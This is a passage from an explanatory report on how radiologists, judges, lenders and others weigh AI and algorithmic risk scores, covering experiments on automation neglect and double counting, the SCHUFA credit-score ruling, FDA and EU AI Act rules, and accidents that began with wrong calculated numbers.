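The model that best fitted the radiologists' answers included both errors, with $b$ at 0.26 and $d$ at 0.88. An AI output that should have multiplied their odds by ten multiplied them by only about 1.8.

Giving the AI too little weight partly cancels out the error of counting the same evidence twice. In the earlier example, the doctor is at 31% and the AI only repeats what they saw, so the right answer is still 31%. If the doctor gives their own evidence full weight and the AI a weight of 0.26, they end up at 39%, much closer than the 64% they would reach by giving both full weight. But they also end up at 39% when the AI's evidence is independent and the right answer is 64%.

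Even this smaller overshoot can change a decision. The radiologists' treatment choices implied that a false alarm was typically half as bad as a miss, which puts the threshold for acting at about 33%. A doctor with that threshold would act on an estimate of 39%, but should have waited because the correct figure was 31%.

When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their own probabilities, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. This is the clearest sign of double counting. Only about 15% of the findings were present by the experts' standard, so an AI probability of 30% looks like evidence in favour. A model with automation neglect alone wrongly predicts that the radiologists would have lowered their probabilities.

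The main patterns remained after the researchers corrected each radiologist's answers for miscalibration. This correction mattered because the radiologists overestimated these findings in general, with probabilities averaging 23%, so perhaps any correct adjustment would have been downwards. The researchers also considered whether radiologists just reported the higher of the two probabilities, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed diagnosis, but the radiologists revised downwards when the AI was confident that nothing was there.

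The estimates depend on strong assumptions. The researchers couldn't observe what each radiologist noticed in an image, so as a proxy they used the probabilities the radiologist had reported for all the findings without the AI. If radiologists noticed things that these probabilities didn't capture, the estimate of the correct answer would be inaccurate. The figures also describe the typical radiologist, but individual weights varied, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI.

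### Dividing the cases instead

If people combine evidence this badly, it might be better not to ask them to. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether each case should be decided by the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the AI's probability. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, but they did worse if they saw its probability. Radiologists also took slightly longer with the AI.

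The best policy depends on what a mistake costs. For airspace opacity, with a radiologist's time at $10 a patient, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a missed finding is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's probability. Compared with leaving every case to radiologists, the most accurate division would reduce costly errors and save $4.90 of their time per patient. Radiologists who combined evidence perfectly should instead see the AI's probability in most cases once a miss was expensive enough.

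A later experiment tested such a division directly. For *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked members of the American public to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They saw the probability that each statement was true according to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had calibrated beforehand, and could also look things up.

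People who saw the AI's probability were right 73.5% of the time, hardly better than the 73.3% they would have achieved by copying the AI. They did worse than the AI when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, but better when it was in between. When the AI put the chance at 50%, which favors neither answer, people were right 62% of the time.

From these results, the researchers predicted how other arrangements would perform, and then tested the predictions on new participants:

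| Who decides | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---:|
| People, without the AI's number | 67.3% |
| People, with the AI's number | 73.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its number | 74.8% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its number | 75.1% |

All the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the new results. As predicted, the last two arrangements were statistically indistinguishable. Once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its number for the rest added almost nothing.

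This experiment also shows that a number can help a lot when people have to make every decision, as they do with a quantity-only tool. Differences in how much evidence people shared with the AI may explain why the fact-checkers gained about six points while the radiologists gained nothing. The radiologists had the same X-ray as their AI. The fact-checkers said they had used outside sources for 64% of statements, while GPT-4o had no internet access, and their unaided judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's. But the tasks and the people also differed in other ways, so this explanation remains uncertain.

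Dividing the cases also leaves nobody overseeing those the AI decides alone, a drawback that neither calculation includes. The division works only if the AI's confident answers remain as reliable as they were in testing, and a fault like the one on the Allegheny child-protection hotline could produce confident answers that no person would see.

### Objections to the radiology experiment

The radiologists worked remotely on old cases, and no patient depended on their answers. The setup still resembled normal work in some ways, since many radiologists read scans remotely for hospitals and the screen was similar to their usual one. Their conclusions disagreed with the experts' about 19% of the time, as did those of the Stanford radiologists who originally read these X-rays for real patients. Paying some participants a bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference. But participants gave a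 probability for each finding, whereas radiologists usually write their reports in prose.

The expert standard is a more serious weakness. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the Mount Sinai panel with the average opinion of the other participants, the share of radiologists the AI outperformed fell from 78% to between 43% and 48%, depending on whether those participants had seen the patient's history. This alternative probably favours the radiologists, because it judges them by people like themselves, and specialists who know the history are likely to be closer to the truth. But the case for letting the AI decide alone depends heavily on which standard is right. The finding that the AI didn't help on average depends less on that choice. With the alternative standards, its average effect ranged from a gain of 0.6 percentage points to a loss of 1.9.

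CheXpert is also old. Its developers published it in 2019, and current systems are much better. A better AI should be more useful, but not necessarily to someone who counts evidence twice. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, worked out mathematically when a more capable AI can make such a person less accurate. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and $\beta$ the weight the person gives the AI, where 1 means full weight. The danger arises when

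$$\lambda>1-\frac{\beta}{2}.$$

This happens to someone who gives the AI full weight once they already have more than half of its evidence, and to someone who gives it a weight of 0.285 only once they have more than about 86%. Underweighting the AI offers some protection, as in the example where it lowered the doctor's estimate from 64% to 39%. Persuading people to trust an AI more could make their decisions worse if they keep double counting.

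A better AI also leaves less for people to add. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky recalculated their fact-checking results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best arrangement still assigned some statements to people, but was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide them all.

Finally, the radiologists had little practice with this AI. They saw 50 examples of its output before starting, and about 60% had used other AI tools, but none had worked with this one for months. Long use seems to change how people respond. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced an approved AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year.

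Rejection rates alone can't show whether the radiologists learned when to trust the AI or just stopped questioning its findings, which would be automation bias. Patient mortality didn't change, and each radiologist was reading nearly twice as many scans a month, which gave them a reason to agree quickly. The AI also flagged clots instead of giving a probability, so the change might not carry over to tools that report a number.

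### Neglect in other experiments

Kong and colleagues also analyzed ChatBench, a dataset of 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. They estimated that people gave the chatbot about a quarter of the weight they should have, close to the figure for the radiologists, although it still raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points. In a simulation, giving GPT-4o its proper weight added another 2.6 points, but doing the same for Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model, added almost nothing. The people and the chatbots shared too little evidence for the researchers to tell whether anyone was double counting it.

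Another experiment casts doubt on describing people's responses with a single weight. For *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid asked 377 Americans to look at photographs of faces and give the probability that each person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's assessment, either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could change their answer. They kept their first answer in 78.6% of 60,252 cases, even though the AI was right 76% of the time and their first answers were right only 61% of the time.

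The formula used for the radiologists again showed automation neglect, but it fitted poorly. A simpler rule fitted better, in which people kept their answer if the AI agreed with it and otherwise moved about halfway towards 50%. Suppose the AI classifies a person as over 21. Under this rule, someone who had put the chance of that at 10% moves to about 32%, but the AI's accuracy justifies only about 23% if its evidence is independent of theirs. Someone who started at 60% stays there, but should move to about 80%. So people can respond too much to an AI that contradicts them and too little to one that agrees with them.

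This could matter for numbers too. Kovach and colleagues reanalysed the radiologists' answers and found signs of the same pattern when the AI's probability was fairly high or low. They regard this as only suggestive. In their own experiment, the AI gave a verdict such as "over 21" without a probability, so people had to guess how strong the evidence was. A figure such as 76% would have removed the need to guess.

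### Can people learn to combine evidence better?

Telling people how accurate the AI is doesn't seem to be enough. Kovach and colleagues gave about half of their participants its overall accuracy and how often it said "over" or "under" for people of each age group. That is all anyone needs to calculate an answer if the AI's evidence is independent of their own. They changed their answers in much the same way as the other participants. On average, people already had a roughly accurate idea of how good the AI was, so they may have learned little from the information.

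The problem may be overconfidence. The fact-checkers gave the AI's number about the right weight but gave their own judgement too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly true, 16% were false, and of those they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. They stayed overconfident even though they saw the correct answer after each of a few dozen statements.

Evidence from professionals is similar but weaker. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalyzed the data on all 227 radiologists for 15 findings, most of them rare. Average accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. Among radiologists who were equally accurate on their own, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from the AI. The difference was about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of calibration, which is as large as the average gain. However,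 it was no longer statistically significant under some other reasonable measures of calibration. It is also only a correlation, so it can't show that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them.

None of these experiments trained people to allow for shared evidence. Agarwal and colleagues say longer studies would be needed to find out whether training or experience can correct the errors. People can't learn this from accuracy figures, because an AI that repeats a doctor's reading and one that adds to it can be equally accurate. A hospital could instead report how often patients turned out to be ill when the doctor's reading and the AI's number both pointed to illness, and how often when only one did. In the worked example, when both pointed to illness, 64% of patients would be ill if the AI were independent, and 31% if it had only picked up the same shadow as the doctor.

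## When does a number work as a decision, in practice and in law?

An operator who combines the evidence perfectly still needs a threshold for acting, and often someone else has already chosen it. Suppose the ward's software shows any risk above 15% in red. The nurse then sees the 18% in red and can tell that someone considers it too high, although the screen recommends nothing in words.

The 15% cut-off is a judgement about harm. By the formula for the action threshold, it is right only if missing a deterioration is about 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. The nurse can't tell from the red figure which ratio the designers used, so can't judge whether to agree with it.

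### How a number becomes advice

Colour bands divide a scale at several cut-offs, and people may make their own bands when the screen has none. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. A scale with many steps can therefore work like one with two or three.

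Sorting a list can have the same effect without any cut-off. Suppose a ward has 30 patients and a specialist nurse has time to visit eight of them before noon. If the software lists them from highest risk to lowest, the nurse will probably start at the top, and the ninth patient won't get a visit. That patient's risk might be 20% on a busy day and 6% on a quiet one, so the threshold, which nobody chose, depends on staffing.

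Requiring sign-off for only one choice makes that choice harder than the other. On the Allegheny hotline, for example, workers needed a supervisor's approval to screen out a report with a very high placement score. A worker with a doubtful case and a long queue then has a reason unrelated to the family to screen the report in.

Fear of blame changes the weights in the threshold formula. Suppose a judge is deciding whether to set money bail, which a defendant must post to leave jail before trial. If the judge thinks that freeing someone who then commits a crime is three times as bad as needlessly setting bail, the threshold for setting bail is a risk of 1/(1+3), or 25%. But people can blame the judge for a new crime, while nobody finds out when a jailed defendant would have behaved well. If dread of that blame makes the new crime seem five times as bad to the judge, the threshold falls to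 1/(1+5), or about 17%, and a defendant with a 20% risk has to post bail. If an official recommendation to release removes the blame, the threshold returns to 25% and the judge frees the same defendant without bail.

### Can a bare score change people's priorities?

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) tested whether a number can change people's priorities on its own, without colours, sorted lists or sign-off rules.

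The experiment involved 2,140 Americans recruited online. About half decided whether to detain or release criminal defendants before trial, and the others decided whether the government should approve home-improvement loans. Both decisions involve more than risk. Detention takes away people's liberty, and the loan programme exists to help applicants whom banks consider too risky. Everyone read short profiles based on real cases. Half of the participants also saw a calculated risk, to the nearest 10%, that the defendant would miss trial or be arrested, or that the borrower would default, but the software didn't suggest a decision.

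If people who see a score decide differently, the score may have changed either how high they think the risk is or how much weight they give it. To tell these apart, Green and Chen had a quarter of the participants estimate risks and the rest make decisions. They didn't ask anyone to do both, because estimating a risk would itself draw attention to it. They used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant, made with or without the score, to approximate what the people making decisions believed.

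In the loan task, the score lowered people's average estimate of the risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3% and made their estimates more accurate. Refusals should have fallen from about 22% to 15% if people had weighed risk as before, according to Green and Chen's simulations, but the actual rate with the score was about 23%. Participants who thought an applicant had a 30% risk of default had an 8.7% chance of refusing the loan if they hadn't seen the score and an 18.8% chance if they had.

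The published equations also imply that refusal becomes more likely than approval at a risk of about 69% without the score and 52% with it. By the threshold formula, people went from treating a needless refusal as about 2.2 times as bad as a default to treating the two as almost equally bad. Both thresholds are extrapolations, because nearly all the risk estimates made with the score were below 46%.

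In the bail task, this tipping point hardly moved (46% without the score and 45% with it), but people reacted more sharply to differences in risk. The chance of detention fell by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% and rose by 8.7 points for one at 60%. In the simulations, this change reduced the detention rate by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, so the gap between the two groups widened from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

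Green and Chen regard both changes as shifts in public policy that nobody voted on. Their view is persuasive for the loans, because greater caution works against the programme's purpose. The bail result is harder to assess, because fewer people in both groups went to jail, and a judge who distinguishes more sharply between a 30% and a 60% risk may be doing what the law intends. Participants did not seem to notice the change in either task. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't.

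The loan result has another possible explanation. Someone who thought an applicant "fairly risky" might have called that 40% without the software but 25% after seeing its percentages, even though they thought the applicant was just as risky. They would make the same decision but give a lower estimate, which the experiment would record as a greater fear of risk. Green and Chen report that their data rule out a different explanation, that the score just made people more confident. The change in how people used percentages is harder to rule out because nobody gave both an estimate and a decision.

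The participants were also members of the public who spent about 19 minutes on the task. Green and Chen cite an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a better-off one. The experiment can't show whether the judges' estimates or their priorities changed, but it suggests that professionals respond to such tools in ways their designers may not intend.

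Recommendations can move people's thresholds too. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people in Britain whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some saw an AI's yes-or-no recommendation, which was right 70% of the time. Others could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation, and a control group had no AI. Accuracy was similar in all groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say yes. Those who only explored the evidence had a threshold that wasn't measurably different from the control group's, but they took much longer than people who saw only a recommendation (48.5 seconds on average, against 28.9).

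Needing less evidence to say yes isn't necessarily worse, although Benk and Miller call this lower standard a hidden bias. People without an AI were very reluctant to say yes, so whether the lower standard is worse depends on which mistakes matter more. The experiment also doesn't show that a number alone leaves people's standards unchanged, because the participants without a recommendation saw evidence rather than a bare score.

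### The same score with and without advice

Courts usually introduce risk scores and recommendations together, which makes their effects hard to separate, but Kentucky introduced them at different times. Its judges already received a risk score for each defendant. In June 2011, they also began to receive a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. The scores stayed the same, and judges received no recommendation for defendants with high scores.

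Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the high-risk cases as a comparison group. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the share of defendants who didn't have to post money bail, from before June 2011 to after. The estimated effect of the recommendation is

$$\Delta_{\text{low and moderate}}-\Delta_{\text{high}}.$$

Subtracting the second term removes anything that made judges more or less lenient with everyone. The recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of about 50%. Albright also compared moderate-risk cases just below the cut-off with high-risk cases just above it. Judges had other reasons to treat the two groups differently, so Albright subtracted the difference that existed before the reform. The relative increase was again about 50%.

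The recommendation depended only on the score, so it gave judges no new information about the defendant. If a recommendation were equivalent to the score behind it, adding one shouldn't have changed judges' decisions. Albright argues that the recommendation let judges share the blame with the legislature that had designed the policy if a released defendant committed a crime. The increase fits this explanation, but judges may also have wanted to save time, or taken the recommendation as a sign of what the legislature expected.

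The recommendation helped Black defendants less than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to respond to it.

The effect may not have lasted. The Intercept (2020) describes a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, who found that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky made the assessments mandatory. By the start of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges were returning to their previous habits. Albright's data stop in 2013, so they miss most of this decline. Both researchers studied the 2011 reform, and their estimates of the initial effect are similar, which suggests that the advice accounted for much of the increase Stevenson found.

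Judges differ greatly in how often they follow even explicit advice. According to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from the recommendation often gave more weight than the tool did to a defendant's criminal record and the seriousness of the charge. If they were estimating risk, they may have been counting evidence twice, like the radiologists. But if they thought a serious charge justified detention for other reasons, they were making a judgement that a risk score leaves to them.

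The Kentucky case shows the effect of adding a recommendation to a score, but not the effect of giving judges a score instead of no tool. A trial could measure both by randomly giving judges no tool, a score, or the same score with a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) provides a statistical framework for experiments on pretrial tools, but it is designed to measure the effect of "algorithmic recommendations" and treats risk scores as an example of them. Albright argues that researchers often merge scores and recommendations in this way.

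### A credit score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only sold information and that its customers made the decisions. It calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and passes this to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

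Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A court in Wiesbaden asked whether calculating a probability could itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held that it could.

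The Court of Justice checked whether there was a decision, whether it rested solely on automated processing, and whether it had a significant effect. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to cover the result of a credit calculation. No one disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. As for its effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers whose scores were too low. The Court of Justice concluded that if a score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit, producing the score is itself a decision about that person.

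The court also wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its calculation to OQ. The bank would have to explain the score, but it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

As a result, Article 22 prohibits this kind of scoring unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In each case, the safeguards must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their side and challenge the decision. People can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, because the law regulated how companies use such scores but not how agencies produce them.

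A supplier therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by leaving out the recommendation. But the ruling depends on the finding that banks almost always refused people with low scores, and it concerns a lender that relied on another company's calculation, so it doesn't cover every score. The same reasoning might apply to a hospital that bought a risk score and almost always followed it, but the court didn't decide that.

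### When American law treats medical software as a device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and many of them need its clearance or approval before they go on sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of this system. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

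1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or a pattern of repeated measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or the results of a published study.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

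In 2022, the FDA wrote that software giving a risk probability or risk score for a specific disease failed the third criterion. *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, a transcript of the guidance by the consulting firm Innolitics, includes the agency's reasoning. The FDA considered a risk score a "specific" diagnostic, preventive or treatment output, which directs professionals instead of supporting them. It also believed that automation bias was more likely with a single output than with a list of options, because people might accept the single output without considering anything else.

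Oddly, this meant that a bare "18%" failed the criterion, while a ranked list of treatments could meet it despite naming actions to take. The FDA was right that people can follow a wrong output that contains no advice, as the students did in the life-support experiment. The military experiment also gives some support to the FDA's preference for lists, since inaccurate advice did the most harm when the aid singled out one best option. But neither experiment suggests that a probability is more likely to mislead people than a list of treatments.

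In January 2026, the FDA dropped the statement about risk scores. It also removed the wording about single outputs, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains, but kept the rule that a specific output fails the third criterion. It added a policy of *enforcement discretion*, under which it doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements even where they apply. The policy covers software that gives a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, and that otherwise meets the criteria.

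The FDA's examples include several tools that only predict a risk:

| What the software predicts | The FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Future heart attacks and similar events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Doesn't intend to enforce |
| The same events within the next 24 hours | Regulates it |
| The same events, also using genetic data with no established relevance | Regulates it |
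| Death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help plan the operation | Doesn't intend to enforce |
| Death during an operation or hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | Regulates it |
| A hospital admission for heart failure, from readings such as daily heart rate and blood pressure | Regulates it |

It is still unclear whether a risk score meets the third criterion. The FDA lists the long-term heart and transplant predictions among tools that give "only one recommendation that is clinically appropriate", but a probability isn't a recommendation. Their place on that list suggests that the agency still thinks they fail the criterion but has chosen not to act. This is less secure for a developer than an exemption, because guidance isn't binding and the FDA can change it. According to the National Law Review, the agency was still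 defending some of its stricter positions in January 2025, when it denied a petition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) adds that the policy's scope remains open, because developers don't know how to judge when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate".

The new policy changes little for tools that warn of an emergency. The FDA no longer lists urgency as a reason for failing the third criterion, but it still considers urgency under the fourth, because a professional in a hurry has no time to review the basis of a recommendation. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the current text, includes the agency's warning that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. The guidance's examples of regulated software include a sepsis alarm and an alert based on hourly oxygen and heart-rate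 readings. A ward score like eCARTv5, whose predictions cover only 24 hours, would almost certainly stay regulated, and so would the tool that showed the nurse 18%.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the inputs and explaining in plain language how they built and tested the software. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient data for the professional. On the child-protection hotline, though, a warning about missing data might not have revealed the false zeros, because a zero looks like a real value.

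Software that offers a list of options can still count as a medical device if the doctor can't see how it produced the list. In one of the FDA's examples, a tool that suggests several possible follow-ups after a mammogram remains a device because the doctor can't see which information it used, which variables mattered most, or enough about the development data to know whether the results apply to the patient.

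### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 also addresses relying too much on a machine. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including credit scoring of individuals and many medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or override it. Those people must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely on the output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias. Because the Act mentions systems that provide "information or recommendations", a tool that reports only a number can fall under the same duty.

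The EU has postponed these requirements until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 is useful because it covers misreading as well as over-reliance. A hospital could test whether its nurses interpret an output correctly by asking them what 18% means and what period it covers. Awareness of automation bias is harder to test, and there's little reason to think it's enough to prevent over-reliance. Warnings didn't stop many of Skitka's students or the life-support students from following wrong outputs. The power to override an output also doesn't help much if the person can't tell when they should override it.

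### Three ways to draw the line

The FDA's third criterion concerns the content of the output, and its fourth concerns whether a professional can review the basis for that output. The SCHUFA case depended on how lenders used the score. These rules serve different purposes, so they needn't agree, but each implies a different view of when a number works as a decision.

Suppose three wards use the same tool, and it shows 18% for a patient on each. On the first ward, nurses see the inputs and decide for themselves what to do. On the second, they also see the inputs but must call the emergency team for any number above 15%. On the third, they decide for themselves but see only the number. A test based on the content of the output would treat all three wards alike. A test based on how people use the number would single out the second ward, and a test based on whether they can review the basis for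 the number would single out the third.

Judging a tool by its output is useful mainly because a developer can apply the test before selling anything. Kentucky's experience also supports drawing the line at explicit advice, since judges there behaved differently once a recommendation accompanied the same score. But a developer could easily avoid the line by replacing "call the team" with an 18% shown in red and leaving the hospital to set the rule for when to call. Green and Chen's loan experiment also suggests that even a number alone may change how people decide.

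Judging the use avoids this problem, because a new label doesn't help a supplier whose customers still follow the score. But the supplier may not know what its customers do. One bank might refuse everyone with a low score while another examines each application, so the same calculation could be a decision for one and only information for the other. Use also changes over time. Kentucky's judges drifted back towards their old habits, and the radiologists who worked with a blood-clot detector rejected fewer of its findings by the second year.

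"Draws strongly" is also hard to measure. A bank that refuses 95% of applicants with low scores may have examined every application carefully and found that the scores were usually right. Comparing applicants who have the same score but differ in other ways would be more informative. Suppose 200 people have the same low score, and 100 of them have strong evidence in their favour that the score left out, such as a new job. If the bank refuses 97 of these 100 and 98 of the others, its staff are adding almost nothing to the score. If it refuses 60 of these 100 and 98 of the others, its staff are clearly using the other evidence, even though the bank still refuses 79% of the 200 applicants.

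Requiring a reviewable basis gives operators something they need to catch errors. It also helps the person affected, which is why the Court of Justice cared about OQ's right to an explanation. But people may not review that basis even when they can, or may review it badly, as most of the misled life-support students did. And a nurse can't work through eCARTv5's 97 variables at the bedside, however clearly the developer lists them.

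## What have accidents shown about trust in calculated numbers?

People can miss a huge error in a number even when they have everything they need to check it. Official inquiries have reconstructed several accidents that began with a calculated number, describing in detail what was on the screen and how people interpreted it. The tools in the five cases below were ordinary software, not machine learning.

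The five accidents have no common fault. Pilots and hospital staff accepted wrong numbers, engineers found reasons to dismiss an alarming one, and a warship's crew acted on a spoken report that contradicted the correct number on their own consoles.

| Accident | Number | Was it right? | Task that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates flight 407, 2009 | Take-off speeds and thrust | No | Checking |
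| Panama radiotherapy, 2000–2001 | Treatment time | No | Checking |
| Space shuttle Columbia, 2003 | Depth of damage from debris | Nobody could know | Combining, deciding |
| Red River flood, 1997 | Peak height of the river | No | Reading, checking |
| Iran Air flight 655, 1988 | Altitude of an aircraft | Yes | Reading |

### A weight typed 100 tonnes too low

On the night of 20 March 2009, an Emirates crew in Melbourne were preparing to fly an Airbus A340 with 257 passengers to Dubai. They used a laptop to calculate the takeoff thrust and the speed at which to raise the nose, both of which depend on the aircraft's weight. The flight management system showed a weight of 361.9 tonnes. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), the first officer meant to add a tonne for last-minute changes and enter 362.9, but typed 262.9. The laptop then calculated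 speeds and thrust for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter.

The crew's procedures included several checks that could have caught this. The captain looked over the laptop's figures, but distractions in the busy cockpit probably made the check less thorough. The two pilots should also have compared aloud the weight in the laptop with the weight in the aircraft's system. They skipped this, probably because of the distractions and because the first officer was confirming the departure clearance with air traffic control.

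The captain then entered the laptop's results into the aircraft's system, and the pilots compared them with a copy on the flight plan. The numbers matched, but the copy had also come from the laptop, so the match showed only that nobody had made a copying mistake.

The first officer then read out both weights. He read 361.9 correctly from the aircraft's system. He had written 262.9 on the flight plan, but he read it out as 326.9 and then revised that to 362.9. He also changed the written figure, thinking he had copied it down wrongly.

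The last check compared two figures for the green dot speed, which is the aircraft's most efficient speed with its flaps and wheels up and depends mainly on weight. The aircraft's system gave 265 knots and the laptop gave 225. The procedure allowed a difference of 2 knots, but the captain accepted 265. The Bureau suggests he may have missed the difference because both numbers ended in 5.

When the first officer pulled back to take off, the aircraft was too slow to fly and its tail hit the runway. The captain called for full thrust, and the aircraft left the ground beyond the end of the runway, hitting a light and several antennae. The crew dumped fuel over the bay and landed safely.

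These pilots could see the wrong input but didn't catch the mistake, although the child-protection hotline case had suggested that people might catch a wrong input if they could see it. One pilot even tried to read the figure aloud, but he knew what the weight should be, so he treated the wrong figure as a writing error. Time pressure doesn't explain the mistake, because the flight was several minutes early.

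The pilots had little chance of noticing that the results were odd, because the aircraft's weight and settings varied so much between flights that no particular take-off speed would have looked wrong. They also couldn't rely on how the take-off felt. Crews often use less than full thrust, so acceleration varies too, and no instrument showed the pilots how much acceleration they needed.

The Bureau found that serious events involving wrong take-off figures had happened at least once a year over two decades, counting only those that somebody reported or investigated. In the worst, a Boeing 747 freighter crashed at Halifax, Canada, in 2004, killing all seven crew. After the Melbourne accident, the Bureau made a safety recommendation to the American aviation regulator and sent an advisory notice to two industry bodies. Its safety actions covered ways to show crews that acceleration is too low,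 and guidance for pilots who fly several types of aircraft.

### Twice the dose in Panama

A similar error at the National Oncology Institute in Panama went unnoticed for months. Staff there used a planning program to calculate how long to irradiate cancer patients, and they had to enter the position of each block that shielded healthy tissue. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent a team of experts and blamed the way staff had entered these data. According to its *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), patients received a dose 100% higher than normal between August 2000 and February 2001.

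The IAEA team found that the radiotherapy machine worked properly and was well calibrated, so testing it would not have revealed that the treatments were the wrong length.

Most of the institute's patients were also unaffected. *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* describes an investigation by physicists from the Pan American Health Organization. Of the 478 patients the institute had treated for pelvic cancers, 56 had both partly blocked beams and treatment times calculated by the program. Only 11 of these 56 had received an acceptable dose.

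A few independent calculations would almost certainly have exposed the fault. Of the 56 patients, 45 had unacceptable doses, so working out the dose by hand for one patient picked at random would have had an 80% chance of finding an unacceptable dose. Checking two patients would have raised the chance of finding at least one to 96%.

The error came to light after the institute's director heard in March 2001 that some patients were reacting unusually badly to treatment. Three had already died, possibly from the radiation. When the IAEA's team reported its first findings, 20 of the overexposed patients were alive, some with serious complications.

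The American nuclear regulator responded with a notice, *Treatment Planning System Errors Result in Deaths of Overseas Radiation Therapy Patients* (2001). It reminded clinics to make sure their planning systems led to the dose the doctor had prescribed, but didn't require anything new.

This case and the Melbourne one only partly fit the four tasks. Both tools gave a number without advice, but the number was a setting for carrying out a decision people had already made. The doctor had chosen the dose, and the crew had decided to fly. Nobody had to weigh the result against other evidence or choose a threshold for acting, so oversight was almost entirely checking.

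### Foam far larger than the test pieces

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers had to work out during the 16-day mission whether the wing could withstand the heat of re-entry.

They used a formula called Crater, which estimates how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which led the official inquiry, gives it as

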